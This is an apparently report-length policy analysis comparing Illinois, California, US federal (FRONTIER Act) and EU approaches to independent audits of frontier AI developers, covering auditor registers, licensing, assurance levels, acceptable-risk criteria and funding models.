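California's two laws instead started with the auditors. AB 1405 requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. The signed text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars unregistered people from selling or conducting audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a group like METR might have to register before checking whether a developer did so, even if the check was voluntary for the developer.

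A registered auditor must give the company a report on the audit's scope and limitations, including material gaps in access, and on its results and the evidence for them. METR already writes its reports in much the same way. The law doesn't require an overall grade, and the auditor has to give the report only to the company that paid for it.

The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors can't examine their own work or assign anyone who had a material role in the audited subject at the company during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

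The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one of these organisations. A developer might still choose to hire one, because a court hearing a claim that the developer's AI caused harm could treat an audit to an identified standard as relevant, though not conclusive.

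California's legislators also considered setting a grade in law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses an earlier version of the bill, under which a state commission would have published a minimum compliance standard and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. These tiers would have graded the AI system, not the auditor's confidence, so a developer could have advertised the advanced tier after either a brief check or a thorough one. The signed law has neither the commission nor the tiers.

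In July the committee noted that California had still not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI. Legislators had included one in several bills but removed it from some, including SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier developers.

### The FRONTIER Act and acceptable risk

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a federally licensed verifier to continually assess whether its safeguards were good enough.

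The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

Suppose a model passes an audit if its expected benefits exceed its expected loss from an accident. A verifier expects the model to bring $100 billion in benefits and thinks the worst plausible accident would cost $5 trillion. If the chance of the accident is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is $150 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently tell these two probabilities apart, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same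 evidence. The criterion would probably fail the reliability test in accounting standards. It also permits a higher expected loss from a model with higher expected benefits.

Still, the sponsors addressed whether the developer's framework is adequate, a question Illinois left out. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Neither Illinois nor the White House accord ties an auditor's finding to such a power.

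The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. That month OpenAI backed the bill's requirement for independent audits but not the whole bill, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If Congress passes the bill, the Illinois audits may never start, because a clause in it would limit state requirements for frontier auditing. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the clause's targets.

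### European rules and the nearest working precedent

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the Code requires independent assessments in some cases. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The outsiders test the model but don't have to conclude whether the developer met a fixed standard. The developer also sets the level of risk it considers acceptable.

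Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are closer to what Illinois wants. Very large online platforms and search engines have to pay for an independent audit every year, and they have published the reports since late 2024. The European Commission's detailed rules for these audits require reasonable assurance. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on the platform's compliance. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion has to explain why. After any result other than "positive", the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify doing something else.

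The rules also combine the separate conclusions into an overall opinion, which is negative if any one conclusion is negative. A platform with 60 duties and an independent 97 per cent chance of meeting each would still have about an 84 per cent chance of a negative overall opinion (1 − 0.97⁶⁰). A platform that missed one minor deadline would get the same overall opinion as one that ignored half its duties, so readers would have to read the separate conclusions to tell them apart.

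Some duties are harder to audit than others, even when the law requires reasonable assurance. An auditor can easily check whether a platform published a report on time, but judging whether it took "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks is as hard as judging whether an AI developer kept a vague promise in its framework.

| Law or proposal | What the auditor has to conclude | Criteria | Assurance level | Who may audit | Who sees the report | Status |
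|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Whether the developer substantially complied | The Act and the developer's framework | None named | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The public and state officials, with redactions | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The results, and whether the company followed its safety rules within the audit's scope | State law and recognised industry standards | None named | Registered auditors | The company | Law, with the register due by 2029 |
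| California SB 813 | Not fixed | Methods that the verifier proposes | None named | Organisations the state designates | No rule for individual reports | Law, with criteria due by 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Whether the developer followed its framework | The framework, which must meet federal minimums | None in the sponsors' summary | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The public and officials, with redactions | Bill |
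| FRONTIER Act, verification | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | None in the sponsors' summary | Licensed verifiers | Federal officials | Bill |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed conclusion, only evaluation results | The developer's own risk thresholds | None named | Qualified independent evaluators | The EU's AI Office, at least in summary | Voluntary, since 2025 |
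| EU Digital Services Act | Whether the platform met each duty | The Act and any codes the platform joined | Reasonable | Independent organisations with proven expertise | The public, with redactions, and regulators | In force |

### The case for common criteria and licensed auditors

A reader of two Illinois audit reports in 2028 may not be able to tell whether one developer was safer or just had an easier framework and a less demanding auditor. Supporters of fixed rules want a law to prevent this. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the state requires no licence, certificate or register for auditors and has no board to discipline bad ones. They think accounting firms have the right methods but need to add expertise in frontier models, while evaluation groups have that expertise but test models instead of attesting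 to compliance.

They compare this with the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where buyers had to inspect every wagon until the Board of Trade defined standard grades. After that, a receipt meant the same thing to everyone. The comparison works for facts that a second inspector can check, but not for judgements about a model's hidden goals. The authors founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain from a licensed profession.

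The Act forbids financial interests, so they overstate its reach when they write that it forbids the research relationships many evaluation groups have with developers. Joint research may not be a financial interest, but a regulator would have to decide whether free use of a developer's models is one. METR accepts such use, so the decision could bar some of the most qualified groups from auditing.

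Trade associations have also asked for professional standards. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said they wanted auditors who answer to clear standards and face legal consequences for misconduct. TechNet later opposed SB 813, whose sponsors meant it to create such standards, arguing that each state would write different ones and that companies might face technically incompatible requirements. That is a reason to want one national standard, but it doesn't help anyone who has to commission an audit before that standard exists.

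### The case against fixing methods too early

A detailed law could require auditors to use tests that no longer work. If a legislature had written Anthropic's tests of automated research into law in January 2026, auditors would have had to keep running them after the company's models reached the top of the scale. The first audits under the Illinois law come about 18 months after the governor signed it, a period that spans several generations of models.

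Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813 and supports the FRONTIER Act, therefore wants the law to set the goal and let competing verifiers choose the methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, supports the bill for a similar reason. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told California's legislators that the field needed a baseline for who can evaluate AI and what they should measure, but also warned that technical requirements in a statute could be obsolete before they took effect.

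This flexibility makes reports harder to compare. Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would propose its own benchmarks, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would decide whether they were adequate. One licensed verifier might spend six weeks attacking a developer's filters while another mostly reads the developer's safety case, and both could conclude that the safeguards were acceptable.

The second fear is that rules will leave auditing to a few large firms. AB 1405 gives some support for this. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the bill's requirements on reports and independence, so they can keep their existing procedures, while other auditors have to build their own.

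Registration fees could add to the problem. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the state's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The law lets the state recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 50 auditors shared the estimated cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a nonprofit with ten staff might leave the field. With 500 auditors, the fee would fall to between $10,000 and $20,000. The state hasn't set the fees, and the final register may cost less, so the fees are a risk, but there is no evidence of harm yet.

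Both sides are partly right because they are mostly worried about different parts of an audit. A law can fix the parts that change slowly, such as rules on conflicts of interest, the definition of "monitored", and a list of facts about access, time and evidence that every report must disclose. It can leave the choice of tests to guidance that experts update every few months. Readers could then compare how thorough two audits were, even if the auditors used different tests.

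Law should fix the level of assurance, but only in part. Without a required level, auditors in Illinois could win business by offering to do less. But requiring reasonable assurance on everything would push auditors to affirm claims that nobody can yet support, or to fill their reports with disclaimers. A legislature could require reasonable assurance on whether the developer ran its tests, kept its records and followed its release rules, and a reasoned opinion on whether its safeguards are adequate.

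### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would judge whether a model's benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe, within rules set by the government. By contrast, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the Government, which answers to Parliament.

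The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. One is the lack of independent verification of safety claims, and another is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. An auditor can't verify that a risk is acceptable until somebody has decided what "acceptable" means. The committee wants targeted legislation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, among other measures. It also asked the Government for a strategy that explains how the different laws will fit together.

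A government threshold would improve on the FRONTIER Act's test only if auditors could measure it. "No more than a one in a million chance per year of 50 deaths" is a clear political decision, but testing can't show that a risk is that low. Officials would also have to turn the threshold into requirements that an auditor can check, such as how quickly a monitor must respond or how many independent safeguards must stand between a model and the outside world.

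California is collecting evidence before setting stricter rules. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 10 November 2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, calls this a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". It also lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape the system for years. For an auditor, this choice may be the most important, because a vague framework leaves little to audit.

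Several contributors have an interest in how California proceeds. One works at Transluce, which would have more work if the state strengthened outside assessment, and another has since joined Anthropic. The report discloses these affiliations.

### Registers, licences and inspectors

Buyers can use a register to identify auditors, but not to judge the quality of their work. California will collect each auditor's qualifications and procedures and publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. If someone reports misconduct, the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. But the audit reports go only to the companies, so outsiders will seldom see enough of a bad audit to complain about it. Complaints would most likely come from the auditor's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

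A licence can be a stricter test. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to find that a verifier was independent of the AI industry before licensing it. They would have to revoke the licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but it might also lead them to list every weakness they can imagine, leaving the developer to guess which ones matter.

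Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but that works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a careless verifier leaves each client with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a careful one leaves each with 0.1 per cent. If both have five clients for five years, the careless verifier has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe (0.99²⁵), compared with 98 per cent for the careful one. An official who initially thought a verifier equally likely to be careless or careful would still put the chance that it was careless at 44 per cent after five years without a catastrophe. The bill lets officials act without waiting for a catastrophe, but they would need their own evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

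Inspecting the auditors would supply some of that evidence. In the United States, the PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets their standards, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, which had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. Brundage and his colleagues want a similar body for AI audits.

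A body that inspects auditors' work could start small, because only a handful of developers would need audits at first. Inspectors could read the working papers for every audit instead of a sample, rerun a few tests, and check whether the auditor had followed up the warning signs it found. By comparing developers' audits, they could also notice if one auditor was consistently more lenient than the others. Finding inspectors would be harder, because the field is so small that many would have to judge former colleagues. They would also need agreed standards to inspect against, and how soon to write those is disputed.

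### Assigned auditors and pooled money

Even a well-inspected auditor has reason to please the company that hires it. Under the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and the Digital Services Act, the audited company chooses its auditor. These laws mainly stop the company from choosing an auditor with an obvious conflict or making the fee depend on the result. If one of eight licensed auditors is known to be lenient, a developer can hire that one every time, whereas random assignment would give it a one in eight chance of getting that auditor.

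Having an auditor assigned would be awkward for a developer that has to show outsiders its most valuable secrets. The developer could reasonably object to an auditor that has poor security or works closely with a rival. A regulator could let the developer reject one auditor, with reasons, and then draw from the remaining names. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning auditors can help, at least alongside other reforms.

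Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a fund, perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and that the fund select and pay the assessors. In 2025 they estimated that this would raise about $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. Even the lower figure would pay for about ten AAL-2 audits. They also propose rotating assessors between companies and setting up a protected channel for reporting interference.

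In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding. California's law lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, so the state has not adopted the idea.

The fund's independence would depend on who paid into it and who ran it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could provide the initial money and an independent nonprofit could run the fund. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked its assessor could threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. A majority of the fund's directors could also come from outside the industry.

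A fund still couldn't make a developer open its logs. It would have to rely on a legal right of access such as the one in Illinois, which lets the auditor see whatever is "reasonably necessary". The Act does not name anyone to settle disputes between the auditor and the developer over what that includes.
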